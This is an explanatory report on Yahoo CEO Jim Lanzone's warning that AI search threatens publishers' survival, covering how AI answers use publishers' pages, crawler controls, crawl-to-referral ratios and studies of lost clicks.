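# Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone's warning that AI search threatens publishers' survival

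## What Jim Lanzone and Rose Wang said

On 21 October 2026 Jim Lanzone, the chief executive of the internet company Yahoo, told a media conference in New York that artificial intelligence threatens the survival of digital publishers. These are organisations that live from the content on their own websites, mainly news organisations but also magazines, recipe sites and product reviewers. Lanzone objected to AI search products, which write an answer from web pages instead of only listing links to them. He argued that these products use publishers' work without sending readers back, and he called this an "existential issue" for the industry, Katz (2026) reported in *Yahoo CEO Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Publishers* for the entertainment trade site TheWrap. On the same panel Rose Wang, the chief operating officer of the social network Bluesky, attacked the hold that a few large technology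 companies have over the internet.

Crawling is the automatic copying of web pages by a search or AI company's software, which follows links from page to page. Referral traffic is the visits a website gets through links on other services. For example, if a local newspaper reports that a school will close, a search engine crawls the report and shows its headline to a parent who searches for the school's name. If the parent clicks, that visit is referral traffic, and the newspaper earns from it by showing an advertisement or offering a subscription. An AI search product can crawl the same report and tell the parent the closing date directly, so the newspaper gets no visit from the reporting it paid for.

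### The panel

The Paley International Council Summit brings together media executives. Frank Bennack, who ran the publishing group Hearst for 28 years, founded it in 1995 with former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger. The host, the Paley Center for Media (2026), a media history nonprofit, gave this year's summit the theme "Power, Platforms, and Perspective" and named Hearst and the accounting firm PwC as the main backers. Lanzone was therefore speaking at an event that a large publisher helps fund, to an audience with good reason to share his worry.

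Lanzone spoke late on the Wednesday morning in a half-hour discussion called "The New Economics of Attention". The agenda in the Paley Center for Media's *Paley International Council Summit* (2026) lists him with Wang and Dennis Mathew, the head of the broadband company Optimum, and names Seema Mody of the business channel CNBC as moderator. The organisers asked whether the next era of the internet would be shaped by open access or by closed systems whose owners control how people find information and who makes money from it. That question suited Lanzone and Wang, since Yahoo and Bluesky both present themselves as open.

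Katz's report appeared about an hour after the session was due to end. The next day, The Media Copilot, a site about AI in journalism, published a second account, Abu-Fadel's (2026) *Yahoo CEO calls AI search an ‘existential issue’ for publishers*. An AI system drafted that article, human editors revised it, and it links to TheWrap for the phrase in its headline, so it is probably not an independent source. No recording of the panel appears to be public. This matters most for Lanzone's traffic figure and Wang's exact words, which this report takes from the Media Copilot article. The speakers' general positions are much more certain, because both had taken them in public earlier in the year.

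### Lanzone's argument

Lanzone began by saying, "For the first 27, 28 years of the internet, there was a social contract." Publishers let search engines crawl their websites, and the search engines sent readers back. Counted from 1995, the year Yahoo became a company, that period ends in 2022 or 2023, around the time OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, puts the start a little later, saying that search referrals became the dominant driver of publishers' revenue around the turn of the century.

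Lanzone's "social contract" was never signed, and is better understood as a custom that lasted because both sides gained from it. Penske, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear on its results page for some searches. The case failed because Penske did not prove that Google had formally agreed to give it any amount of traffic in return for content, according to *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026), published three weeks before the summit. Neither side can enforce such a custom when the other stops gaining from it, or finds that it can keep its own benefit without giving anything in return.

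According to Lanzone, AI search products still crawl publishers' pages and depend on them as much as the old search engines did. But they now answer the question themselves, and fewer users click through to the page behind the answer. In an earlier interview, in Search Engine Land's *Yahoo CEO*, he singled out Google's AI Mode, a conversational search that replaces the usual list of results with an AI answer, as "the biggest challenge".

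Lanzone said publishers' traffic had fallen by 60% to 70%. As Abu-Fadel pointed out, he did not name the publishers or give a period. It is also unclear whether he meant all visits or only those from search engines, which could differ greatly for a publisher with many subscribers or newsletter readers. In Digiday's *Media Briefing*, Barry Diller, whose company IAC owns the magazine publisher People Inc., says the publisher has lost 65% of its Google referrals. Losses this large may not be typical, though. Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) cites figures from the audience-measurement firm Chartbeat showing that search referrals fell over two years by 60% for small publishers but 22% for large ones.

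"You can't run a business that way," Lanzone said. He assumes, without saying so, that publishers' income depends on visits from search. That is plainly true of a site that lives on ads shown to people who arrive from Google, and a large enough drop in those visits could close it. A newspaper with a million paying subscribers could lose the same percentage of its search traffic and be hurt, but still keep its newsroom open.

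Lanzone asked only that AI companies link more strongly to the sources behind their answers. They could keep crawling publishers' pages and showing AI answers where they do now. Whether better links would help depends on why readers stop at the answer. Some may never notice the links, and better ones could bring them back. Others have already learned what they wanted to know, so the design of the link hardly matters to them. Lanzone himself says the answer makes the visit unnecessary, which seems to describe the second group, so his remedy may not help much.

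Lanzone has also tried to persuade AI companies that sending readers to publishers is in their own interest. Search Engine Land reported him saying that publishers "deserve" the traffic and that without healthy publishers there will be nothing to build good answers from. This seems right for the industry as a whole, but it is a weaker reason for any one company to act. A company that keeps readers on its own page gets the whole benefit, while the loss of a publisher hurts every AI search product that used its pages, so each company would do best to leave supporting publishers to its competitors.

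### What "existential" means here

Lanzone used "existential" to mean that if readers stay on AI search services, publishers will not earn enough to pay for what they publish and will close. He was not referring to the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, which is what the word often means in discussions of AI.

The two senses have become easy to confuse, partly because people inside AI companies use both. Court documents from a copyright case, which came to light a month before the summit, showed Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, describing an "existential threat" facing publishers. The newsletter that carried The Information's *AI Executives Fret About Existential Threat AI Poses—to Publishers* joked that AI people feared the technology might wipe out publishers as well as humanity. Equally dire language had appeared in the headline of NPR's *Online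 news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), fifteen months before Lanzone spoke.

Turley's phrase carries some weight as evidence because his product competes for publishers' readers, so he has little to gain by saying that publishers are in danger. It is still an opinion about the future, with no estimate of how many publishers would fail or how soon.

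Even in the business sense, the claim is strong. A publisher can survive serious problems such as falling revenue, layoffs and a smaller newsroom, and the industry can survive the failure of some publishers. Lanzone was talking about the industry, so evidence that a number of sites are losing visitors only partly supports him. The losses would also have to be widespread, large relative to income, and hard to make up from other sources.

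### Wang's argument

Wang's criticism went beyond search. She described the present as an era of "technofeudalism", comparing the dominant platforms to landowners who collect value from the creators and developers working on their land. She argued that users should control more of their own identities and data. She also called Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic "monarchists", apparently meaning that they favour an internet ruled by a few people.

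She had made a similar case at the SXSW festival in London in June. She said social media is "controlled by a few corporations" that "control speech all over the ...", according to Shopifreaks' *Bluesky COO Rose Wang takes aim at X and Facebook* (2026). She called X and Facebook "basically AI companies at this point". We Are Resonate's *Bluesky’s Rose Wang Slams Facebook and X* (2026) describes the talk as a complaint that these networks had abandoned their original purpose by putting automation ahead of human connection.

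In New York she also proposed that companies that support an open internet send traffic to one another. Lanzone wants the companies that have the readers to send more of them to other sites, while Wang's plan relies on smaller companies and doesn't need Google's or OpenAI's consent. But such an exchange can only pass around the visitors its members already have. If most people begin their searches somewhere else, a publisher that has lost half its search traffic will not get it back from Bluesky.

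Lanzone and Wang also disagree, at least implicitly, about what went wrong. Lanzone sees the old arrangement between search engines and publishers as fair until AI search upset it. Wang's comparison with landowners implies that depending on a few platforms was bad for publishers from the start, however valuable the readers were. A publisher that accepts her view would not be satisfied with better links from Google, because Google could remove them again.

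### What their companies stand to gain

Lanzone has worked in both search and publishing, the two sides of the arrangement he was defending. According to the speaker biographies in the Paley Center for Media's *Paley International Council Summit*, he was chief executive of the search engine Ask.com and later spent nearly a decade running CBS Interactive, whose brands included the technology site CNET. He led the dating app Tinder before joining Yahoo, which is both a search company and a publisher.

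Yahoo is a publisher, with brands including Yahoo News, Yahoo Finance and Yahoo Sports, and it loses readers to other companies' AI answers. Lanzone told advertisers in March that Yahoo was "a top publisher whose content is also taken by other AI answer engines", according to AdExchanger's *Yahoo Says Its AI Isn’t Bad For Publishers* (2026). But Yahoo has become less of a publisher under his management. While cleaning up the company, he sold properties including the news site TechCrunch and the sports network Rivals, and he now describes Yahoo as "very profitable" (Fortune, 2026).

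Yahoo is also a portal, a site people use to find and reach other sites. At the summit, Lanzone said he wanted the company to return to its earlier role as a gateway to content across the internet. That role depends on other publishers' content, so Yahoo has a commercial reason to want them to stay in business, even where they compete with it for advertising.

Yahoo has also had its own AI search product since January, Yahoo Scout, which writes answers and links to its sources. AdExchanger reported that Yahoo pitched Scout to advertisers in March as a way to target their ads better. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Yahoo Launches Pivot Search, Yahoo Scout App & More* that Scout had produced more than 3 billion answers by 10 November, when Yahoo ended its test phase. Search is an attractive business to expand in. Lanzone argued in April, in Semafor's *Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone says Trump's tariffs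 hit its advertising business*, that advertisers cut performance-based advertising, the kind that search engines sell, last.

His remedy is therefore also a selling point. If regulators or public pressure forced every AI search company to link more prominently, Google would have to change its products, while Yahoo could say that it had done so from the start. The phrase "social contract" had also already appeared in Yahoo's promotion. According to the announcement for Fast Company's *Yahoo’s AI Comeback* (2026), an interview with Lanzone in March, Scout would restore a healthier "search social contract". Yahoo's commercial interest doesn't make his account of publishers' losses false, and other people's traffic data can confirm or refute it. That interest is a better reason to be careful about his suggestion that an AI answer with good links, such as Scout's, is part of the solution.

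Yahoo has at least committed to more than links. Three weeks after the summit, it became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which lets publishers earn money when AI search uses their content, according to Guaglione (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*.

Wang's interest is simpler, because Bluesky competes with X and Meta's networks for users. It is tiny beside them, with 40 employees and just over 44 million users in June, many of whom had left X after the 2024 US election. People she persuades that the big platforms behave like landlords might join Bluesky, and a pact among open-internet companies to exchange traffic would bring it more visitors. The pact might also bring visitors to Yahoo, though Yahoo is an odd ally for her because it licenses the AI in Scout from Anthropic, the company of one of her three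 "monarchists".

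## How a publisher's page becomes an AI answer

Search engines and AI search products both start by copying the publisher's page. They differ in what they do after someone types a question, which is the stage Lanzone objects to.

### The article in ordinary search

Google's crawler, Googlebot, copies the local newspaper's report on the school closure, and Google adds the copy to its index, the database it searches in place of the live web. When a parent types the school's name, Google's ranking systems pick the pages in the index that fit best and put them in order. The parent sees a list of titles, each with a link and a snippet, which is a line or two of text from the page, and has to click through to the report to find out where the pupils will go.

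Even here, the newspaper gets no visitor if the snippet happens to include the closing date and the parent wanted nothing else. But a snippet is a short excerpt from a single page, so it can rarely replace the article.

### The article in AI search

Google explains in a guide for website owners that AI Overviews and AI Mode draw on the same index. First, a language model interprets the question and writes several related searches, a step called query fan-out. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", these might cover the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and prevention. If a parent asks what the school's closure means for their child, the searches might cover the closing date, the new school and the bus routes.

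Google's ranking systems then retrieve pages for each of these searches, and the model, a version of Google's Gemini, receives the relevant information from them along with the question. This step, called grounding, lets the model use an article published this morning even if its training ended months ago. The model writes one answer, and Google attaches links to pages that support it. Google also fills any advertising slots on the results page, so the parent sees those ads without clicking a link, while the newspaper's ads load only if the parent visits its site.

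Until the model writes the answer, Google does what a search engine has always done, only with more searches. After that, the parent can read the closing date from the newspaper and the bus routes from the council in one paragraph, without opening either page. The newspaper has supplied part of the answer and received a link, which the parent may or may not click.

The newspaper may not know this happened. Google works from the copy in its index, so it can use one crawl for any number of answers without contacting the newspaper's website each time somebody asks.

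### What the user sees in each product

An AI Overview appears on the ordinary results page, usually above everything else. Users cannot turn the feature off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but after searching they can choose a "Web" filter that shows only links. The overview has links within and beside its text, and the usual results follow further down. Users can therefore reach the newspaper's page through a citation in the overview or through the list of results.

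AI Mode has no such list, so it leaves only the first of these. Its links sit inside the response, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Google's *AI features and your website* notes that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so they can cite different pages for the same question. In June 2026 AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than a billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

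ChatGPT search and Microsoft's Copilot also answer in a conversation. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, its answers had links in the text and a "Sources" button below that opened a list of the pages in a sidebar. Copilot began in 2023 as Bing Chat, which marked its statements with small numbers and listed the matching links under the answer. In both products, the full list of sources appeared beside or below an answer that already read as complete.

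These designs change often. In May 2026, Google announced five changes to the links in AI Overviews and AI Mode. One adds a section called "explore new angles" at the end of many responses, after the answer itself, according to *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land.

### How often AI Overviews appear

The best recent measurement comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). From 13 March to 21 April 2026, the three researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States across 19 subject categories. They ran each search in an automated browser with no search history. When an AI Overview appeared, they saved its text, its sources and the page's other links, then downloaded the cited pages.

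Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview. Google showed one for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 84% of those that began with "how", compared with 9.5% of searches not phrased as questions. The rate also varied by subject, at 46% for hobbies and leisure and 7.5% for politics. The low rate for politics fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, although the rate for health was well above average at 27%.

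The 13.7% covers trending searches, not all Google searches. Trending searches are mostly short and topical, and about half of this sample was about sport. People look up how to descale a kettle or contest a parking fine all year round, but such questions rarely trend, so the rate for everyday searches could well be higher. This also means that a site that relies on guides and explanations faces AI Overviews much more often than one whose readers search for the names of people in the news. Breaking news still offers only partial protection. On 2 April, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission around the Moon, the rate rose to 32%.

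Xu and colleagues also compared the sources of each AI Overview with the other links on the same page. The typical AI Overview cited eight pages. Nearly 30% of the websites cited did not appear among the first-page results, which the researchers take as a sign that Google selects sources for answers differently from how it ranks results. Query fan-out may explain much of this, since a page can rank highly for one of the model's extra searches and poorly for the words the user typed. An AI Overview can therefore cite a newspaper that is missing from the first page of results, or cite competitors of the top-ranked newspaper instead of the newspaper itself.

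Social networks, video sites and forums supplied half of the links on Google's first page of results but only 14% of the citations in its AI Overviews. Google's answers rely more than its results pages do on websites that somebody edits and pays for, which supports Lanzone's claim that AI search depends on publishers. At least half of the cited pages carried display advertising.

The evidence on Google's own advertising is weaker. Sponsored links appeared on only 2% of the pages with an AI Overview, and never inside the overview. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google keeps its advertising income while publishers lose theirs, but the study did not measure income or clicks, and few people who look up a match result are about to buy something.

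### How faithful the answers are

Xu and colleagues used another company's AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to check the answers against their sources. It split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98.

The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. In 42% of the AI Overviews, every claim had support.

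The true failure rate is probably lower than 11%, for two reasons. The researchers did not check posts and videos on social platforms, so a claim that rested on a YouTube video counted as unsupported. If all the doubtful claims in AI Overviews that cited such platforms were supported, the rate would fall to about 5%. Some pages had also changed before the researchers downloaded them. This affected weather forecasts most, but also searches such as "school closings for tomorrow", where a school district may update its page every few minutes.

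The audit measured only whether the answers match their sources, so a supported claim may repeat a publisher's mistake and an unsupported one may still be true. A close match can hurt publishers, because readers would learn to click through and check if AI Overviews regularly garbled the articles behind them. With around nine in ten claims supported, the answers are accurate enough for most people to stop there, even though they can't tell which claims are unsupported without visiting the sources.

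### Three uses of one page

An AI company can use its copy of an article in three ways. Indexing stores the article so a search can find it. Training uses the text to adjust a model's internal numbers so the model gets better at producing language and recalling facts. Grounding gives the article to a trained model to use in one answer. Indexing has traditionally brought visits to publishers' sites, and grounding can bring some through citations. Training brings none, because the model learns from millions of pages and keeps no link to any of them.

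A publisher might reasonably want to allow indexing, charge for training and decide about grounding case by case. Its oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file on its website that lists crawlers by name and tells each which pages to leave alone. The file can separate the three uses only if the AI company gives each use its own name. The main names and settings are currently these:

| Company | Indexing | Training | Grounding |
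|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Googlebot | Google-Extended | "Search generative AI" setting for AI Overviews and AI Mode; Google-Extended for the Gemini app |
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | Claude-SearchBot | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot, Claude-User |

OpenAI and Anthropic run separate crawlers for training and search, so a newspaper can block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT search. Google uses Googlebot for both ordinary search and AI search. Google-Extended is a robots.txt entry that publishers can use to tell Google not to train Gemini on a page or use it in the Gemini app, but Googlebot still copies the page.

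For two years, publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only by blocking Googlebot or forbidding snippets, and both steps also damaged their listings in ordinary search. Google began testing a separate setting in June 2026, under pressure from the UK's competition regulator, and made it available to all websites worldwide on 31 August, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported. If a site opts out, AI Overviews and AI Mode no longer link to it or use its content in their answers. Google says that opting out does not affect a site's ranking in ordinary results. The setting does not cover AI training, so a publisher that wants to refuse that too has to use Google-Extended as well.

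Opting out keeps the newspaper's article out of the answer, but the answer may well appear anyway. Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the setting, says that content from other sites will remain available and "may appear similar to yours". If a rival newspaper has rewritten the story about the school, the parent can read the closing date in an AI Overview that cites the rival. The setting is most useful for material that nobody else has and least useful for news that several outlets report within the hour.

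Publishers have also had little information to base the choice on. When the setting went worldwide, Google's reports showed how often a site appeared in AI features but not how many people clicked. Google's guide now describes click figures too, so a publisher can at least estimate what it would give up.

### Where the controls fall short

All of these controls rely on the AI company to respect them. A robots.txt file is a request, and a crawler can ignore it. In August 2026 the measurement firm TollBit found that 15% of the AI page fetchers it tracked in Europe had reached pages that robots.txt disallowed, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026).

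Companies also disagree about what counts as crawling. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. In December 2025 OpenAI removed its statement that ChatGPT-User obeys robots.txt, reasoning that a fetch on a user's behalf is not automated crawling. Anthropic has promised that all three of its crawlers, including the equivalent Claude-User, will obey robots.txt. OpenAI has a point, because a web browser also fetches pages for its user and nobody expects it to check robots.txt. Unlike a browser, though, ChatGPT shows the user a summary instead of the newspaper's page and its advertisements.

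A publisher that does not want to rely on a promise can have crawlers blocked before they reach its website. The largest provider of this service is Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Blocking works well against crawlers with a single purpose, but not against Googlebot, because a newspaper that blocks it disappears from Google. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear complained in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, published by Cloudflare in July 2026, that publishers could hardly take part in Google's search without also taking part in its AI. Google's new setting has since addressed much of that complaint, though publishers still have to trust Google to apply it.

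A common standard may eventually replace this collection of names and settings. *AIPREF update* describes a plan to let websites state which uses of their content they permit, in robots.txt or in data attached to each page. These statements would still be requests that crawlers could ignore, but they would name the use, so a publisher would not have to keep track of every company's crawlers. Google said in October 2026 that it intends to support a shared signal of this kind for training, according to the *Changelog* for its crawler documentation.

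### Crawl-to-referral ratios

Publishers often sum up the change with the number of pages a company copies for each visitor it sends back. *The New York Times* and other publishers used this figure in September 2026 in their copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers put Google at about 2 pages per visitor in 2015 and 18 by June 2025, and OpenAI at 1,500, in their brief.

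The figures come from Cloudflare. Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* how Cloudflare calculates the ratio it has published since mid-2025. It divides the number of pages a company's crawlers request by the number of page visits labeled as coming from a click on one of that company's websites. It is unclear whether the 2015 figure was calculated the same way.

TechnologyChecker's *Search engine market share* gives more recent figures from Cloudflare's data. In the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was 4.9 pages per visitor for Google, 37 for Microsoft, 309 for OpenAI, 988 for Anthropic and 1,083 for the AI search company Perplexity. This is about a quarter of the brief's figure for Google and about a fifth of its figure for OpenAI.

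The ratio also falls when a company crawls less, so the drop in Google's ratio doesn't show that it now sends publishers nearly four times as many readers. In one week of June 2025 Google's ratio dropped by 19%, which Belson and Rhea attribute to a fall in Googlebot's activity. The rise from 2 to 18 may likewise partly reflect heavier crawling. The ratios of AI companies swing even more. Perplexity's was 153 in the second quarter of 2026 and seven times higher in the third, while Anthropic's fell by four-fifths.

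Cloudflare's ratio also misses some of the readers who arrive from the ChatGPT or Claude app, because many apps do not attach the label that shows where a visitor came from. The ratios for those companies therefore come out too high. Cloudflare also adds all of a company's crawlers together, including those that collect training data and cannot send visitors, so a company in the middle of a large training effort looks worse than one that only runs a search product.

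Search rose from 2.6% of AI crawlers' requests in January 2026 to 10.6% in September, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), while training fell from a peak of 53% in June to 44%. The share of OpenAI's requests that came from its search and user-driven software grew from about a fifth to 45%. This probably explains some of the fall in OpenAI's ratio, and it means a larger share of its crawling now feeds answers that can include a link.

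The ratio's most serious gap concerns Google. The ratio counts copies, but Google can reuse one copy of a page across a million answers. Google could answer far more questions on its own page and keep its ratio at 5, provided that it also crawled less. Its visitor count also combines clicks from ordinary results with clicks from AI Overviews. The ratio is a fair measure of how much crawling a publisher puts up with for each visitor, but a poor measure of substitution, the use of an AI answer in place of a visit. Measuring substitution requires observing what users do when an answer appears.

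Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells tools that detect and block crawlers and is building a market in which AI companies pay for content. In *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights*, Lee and Payne present a dashboard that shows Cloudflare's bot-management customers their own ratios, partly for use in negotiations with AI companies. Cloudflare has little reason to falsify the counts, but it gains from choosing a measure that makes AI companies look bad.

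### What happened to publishers that blocked AI crawlers

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) found that about three-quarters of the large news sites it studied had shut out AI companies at some point, mostly from mid-2023 onwards. Although AI companies appear to return little to publishers, the paper found that shutting them out seems to have reduced the sites' visitor numbers.

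The researchers followed 30 news sites, including those of CNN, the BBC and *The New York Times*, and used old copies of robots.txt to find the week each began blocking. They compared the change in visits at a site that had just started blocking with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that visits to both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. That seems reasonable here, because their traffic moved together in the weeks before. When they repeated the analysis with invented blocking dates, the effect mostly disappeared.

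Within six weeks of blocking the crawlers, weekly visits were about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been. The press has also quoted a loss of 23%, but 7% is the main estimate in the April 2026 version of the study. Part of the drop could be the lost crawler visits, if the traffic data counted crawlers as visitors. To check this, Zhao and Berman used a panel of American households whose browsing a research company records. The estimated loss was similar, at 6.5%, but the panel was small, and the result is consistent with anything from a 14% loss to a 2% gain. The estimates stayed negative over time, but after about 20 weeks they were no longer distinguishable from zero. There was no clear effect among smaller publishers.

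The researchers favor the explanation that chatbots mention a newspaper less often once it blocks them, so fewer people think of going to its website. Lost clicks from chatbots probably mattered less, because chatbots sent very few visitors before 2024. But blocking a training crawler affects only models trained later and cannot remove articles that a chatbot has already learned from, so it is not obvious how fewer mentions could reduce a newspaper's visits by 7% within six weeks. The comparison group was also small, since 24 of the 30 sites eventually blocked. The result is a good reason to doubt that blocking brings readers back, but it is weaker evidence that blocking drives them away.

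The main analysis also stops in May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. Most of the sites were blocking chatbot companies that sent them almost no visitors. A publisher that uses Google's new setting would withdraw from AI answers that reach billions of people but stay in the ordinary results below them. The study cannot show whether more of those people would then scroll down and click.

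## What happens to clicks when an AI answer appears

An AI answer loses a publisher a visit only if the user would otherwise have clicked, and many users would not have. As much as 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, according to figures from the research firm SparkToro that UCLA Anderson Review quotes. Some of these searches have nothing to do with AI. For example, someone who looks up the time in Tokyo reads it at the top of the page and leaves, as they would have done ten years ago.

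To measure how an AI answer affects clicks, researchers have to compare searches that show one with similar searches that don't. This is difficult because Google tends to show AI Overviews for questions, and people with a question often need only one fact, so they might click less than other users even without an overview.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw the overviews. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. On a desktop computer, each installed a browser extension, a small program that can record browsing and change a page before the user sees it. The researchers used the extension to check the previous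 20 days of browsing and excluded people who rarely searched. They followed the remaining 1,065 participants for two weeks each.

The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 randomly chosen participants and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's ordinary pages, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for all their searches. More than 95% of participants in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure, so they probably didn't adjust their behavior to suit the researchers.

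Google showed an AI Overview, or would have shown one, for 42% of searches. On those searches, participants who saw the overview made 0.38 organic clicks per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by those for whom the extension hid it. Organic clicks here are clicks to outside websites from any unpaid part of the page, including the sources cited in the overview. The share of searches without any click rose from 54% to 72%. In June 2026, Agarwal and Sen revised their estimates slightly, to 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches, PPC Land reported.

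When a search did not trigger an overview, the extension had no overview to hide, and the two groups made 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the extension had slowed the page down or annoyed people, their clicks would probably have changed on these searches too.

The 38% fall in clicks applies only to searches with an overview. Across all searches, the loss is roughly 15%, calculated from the averages in the April draft. This is the better figure to compare with a publisher's total traffic from Google. It would grow if Google showed overviews more often, and it is probably larger for a how-to site than for a sports site.

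Overviews could make up for some of the lost clicks by encouraging people to search more. Participants who saw them made about 98 searches in two weeks, not measurably different from the group without them. But the estimate is imprecise enough that overviews could have raised the number of searches by a fifth without the experiment detecting it. The click totals are more precise. Over the two weeks, participants made about 16 clicks from searches with an overview, compared with about 24 when the extension hid it.

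### Which links lose the clicks

More than 80% of the overviews appeared at the top of the page, and these account for almost the whole effect. With an overview at the top, participants made 0.32 clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. With an overview further down, they made 0.68 clicks when it was visible and 0.69 when it was hidden.

Moving the overview down the page might not restore publishers' clicks. Google decides where each overview goes, and it may put it lower when it expects the user to want a particular website. Those users would click through wherever the overview appeared. Agarwal and Sen point out that only an experiment that varied the position at random could show whether position itself affects clicks.

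The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. It received 0.23 clicks per search without an overview at the top and 0.12 with one, a drop of nearly half. The second and third results had the next largest losses.

Links inside the overview replaced few of the missing clicks. Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket, a site about competition policy, that citations supplied about 8% of all clicks. If that is a share of the clicks on pages with an overview, 100 overviews produced about three clicks on cited sources. The typical overview that Xu and colleagues examined cited eight pages, so each cited page would get an average of one click every few hundred appearances.

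Some websites may do much better. One site switched off Google's AI features and estimated from the change in its traffic that they had supplied 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). It did not necessarily lose a fifth of its visitors by opting out, because its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks at the same time. The estimate also comes from a single site and covers AI Mode as well as AI Overviews.

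The drop in clicks was similar for men and women and across racial groups. It was larger for people over 37, who made 0.32 fewer clicks per search when an overview appeared, compared with 0.18 fewer among younger participants. It was also nearly twice as large among people who were comfortable using AI tools. If more people become comfortable with AI, the loss per search could grow even if the overviews stay the same.

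### What users and advertisers noticed

After the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. Average scores were between 4.0 and 4.1 out of 5, with or without overviews. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the overviews took traffic from publishers without measurably improving search for users. *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, a second experiment cited in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), reached the same conclusion.

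The ratings are a coarse measure, though, because participants judged Google as a whole, and most of the group without overviews did not realize that anything was missing. An overview that saves someone 20 seconds a few times a day is useful, but it might not change their rating on a five-point scale. The click data suggest that many people found what they needed in the overview, because they stopped looking after reading it.

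Clicks on advertisements did not change either, at about two per 100 searches in both groups. This fits the publishers' complaint that Google keeps its income while visits to their sites fall. But Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that the experiment could have missed a modest change because such clicks are so rare.

The experiment is the best evidence available on AI Overviews, but it covers a narrow setting. All the participants used desktop computers, while many people search mainly on their phones, where an overview takes up more of the screen. People who take paid surveys may also browse differently from everyone else. The clicks went to websites of every kind, including shops and forums, so the loss for news publishers could have been larger or smaller than 38%. The researchers took overviews away from people who had been seeing them for well over a year, which may not have exactly the opposite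 effect of introducing them.

### The group in AI Mode

AI Mode reduced clicks by about 31%. Participants using it made 0.36 clicks per search, while the group using Google's ordinary pages made 0.52 across all its searches. In AI Mode, 70% of searches ended without a click, compared with 60% on the ordinary pages and 50% when the extension hid the overviews.

These numbers are much less reliable than those for AI Overviews because many people left the group, either by uninstalling the extension or by adding another that forced Google to show a plain list of links. Those who stayed presumably disliked AI Mode less, and may have been more willing to accept its answers without clicking.

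Agarwal and Sen treated each conversation as a single search, however many follow-up questions it contained, and counted all its clicks. This raises the number of clicks per search in AI Mode, so the true difference could be larger than 31%.

The extension also sent every search to AI Mode, even when someone had typed their bank's name and only wanted a link to it. Normally, people can choose AI Mode for questions that suit it. Forced use probably explains much of the group's low satisfaction (2.9 to 3.2 on the same three questions). It also makes the click figures a poor guide to normal use of AI Mode.

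### Wikipedia before and after AI Overviews

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the effect on one large website over a longer period. They chose Wikipedia because its foundation publishes each article's monthly visits from search engines. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024. The researchers compared search visits to English articles before and after that month with visits to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet introduced the feature. Like Zhao and Berman's study of blocked crawlers, this is a difference-in-differences comparison, which removes any change the editions share.

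In the October 2026 version of the paper, monthly search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45% relative to the German edition and by 4.82% relative to the French. Each comparison covered about half a million articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. Wikipedia lost these visits even though it is among the sources that AI answers cite most often, which suggests that citations don't make up for lost clicks on other sites either.

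When the researchers reran the analysis as if the overviews had arrived in March 2024, they found no effect, which suggests that the English edition was not already falling behind. The result also held when they allowed for the editions drifting apart for unrelated reasons, but only up to 40% of the largest drift seen before May 2024 in the German comparison and 35% in the French. This is a fairly thin margin, because a drift as large as one that had already happened would leave the fall in doubt.

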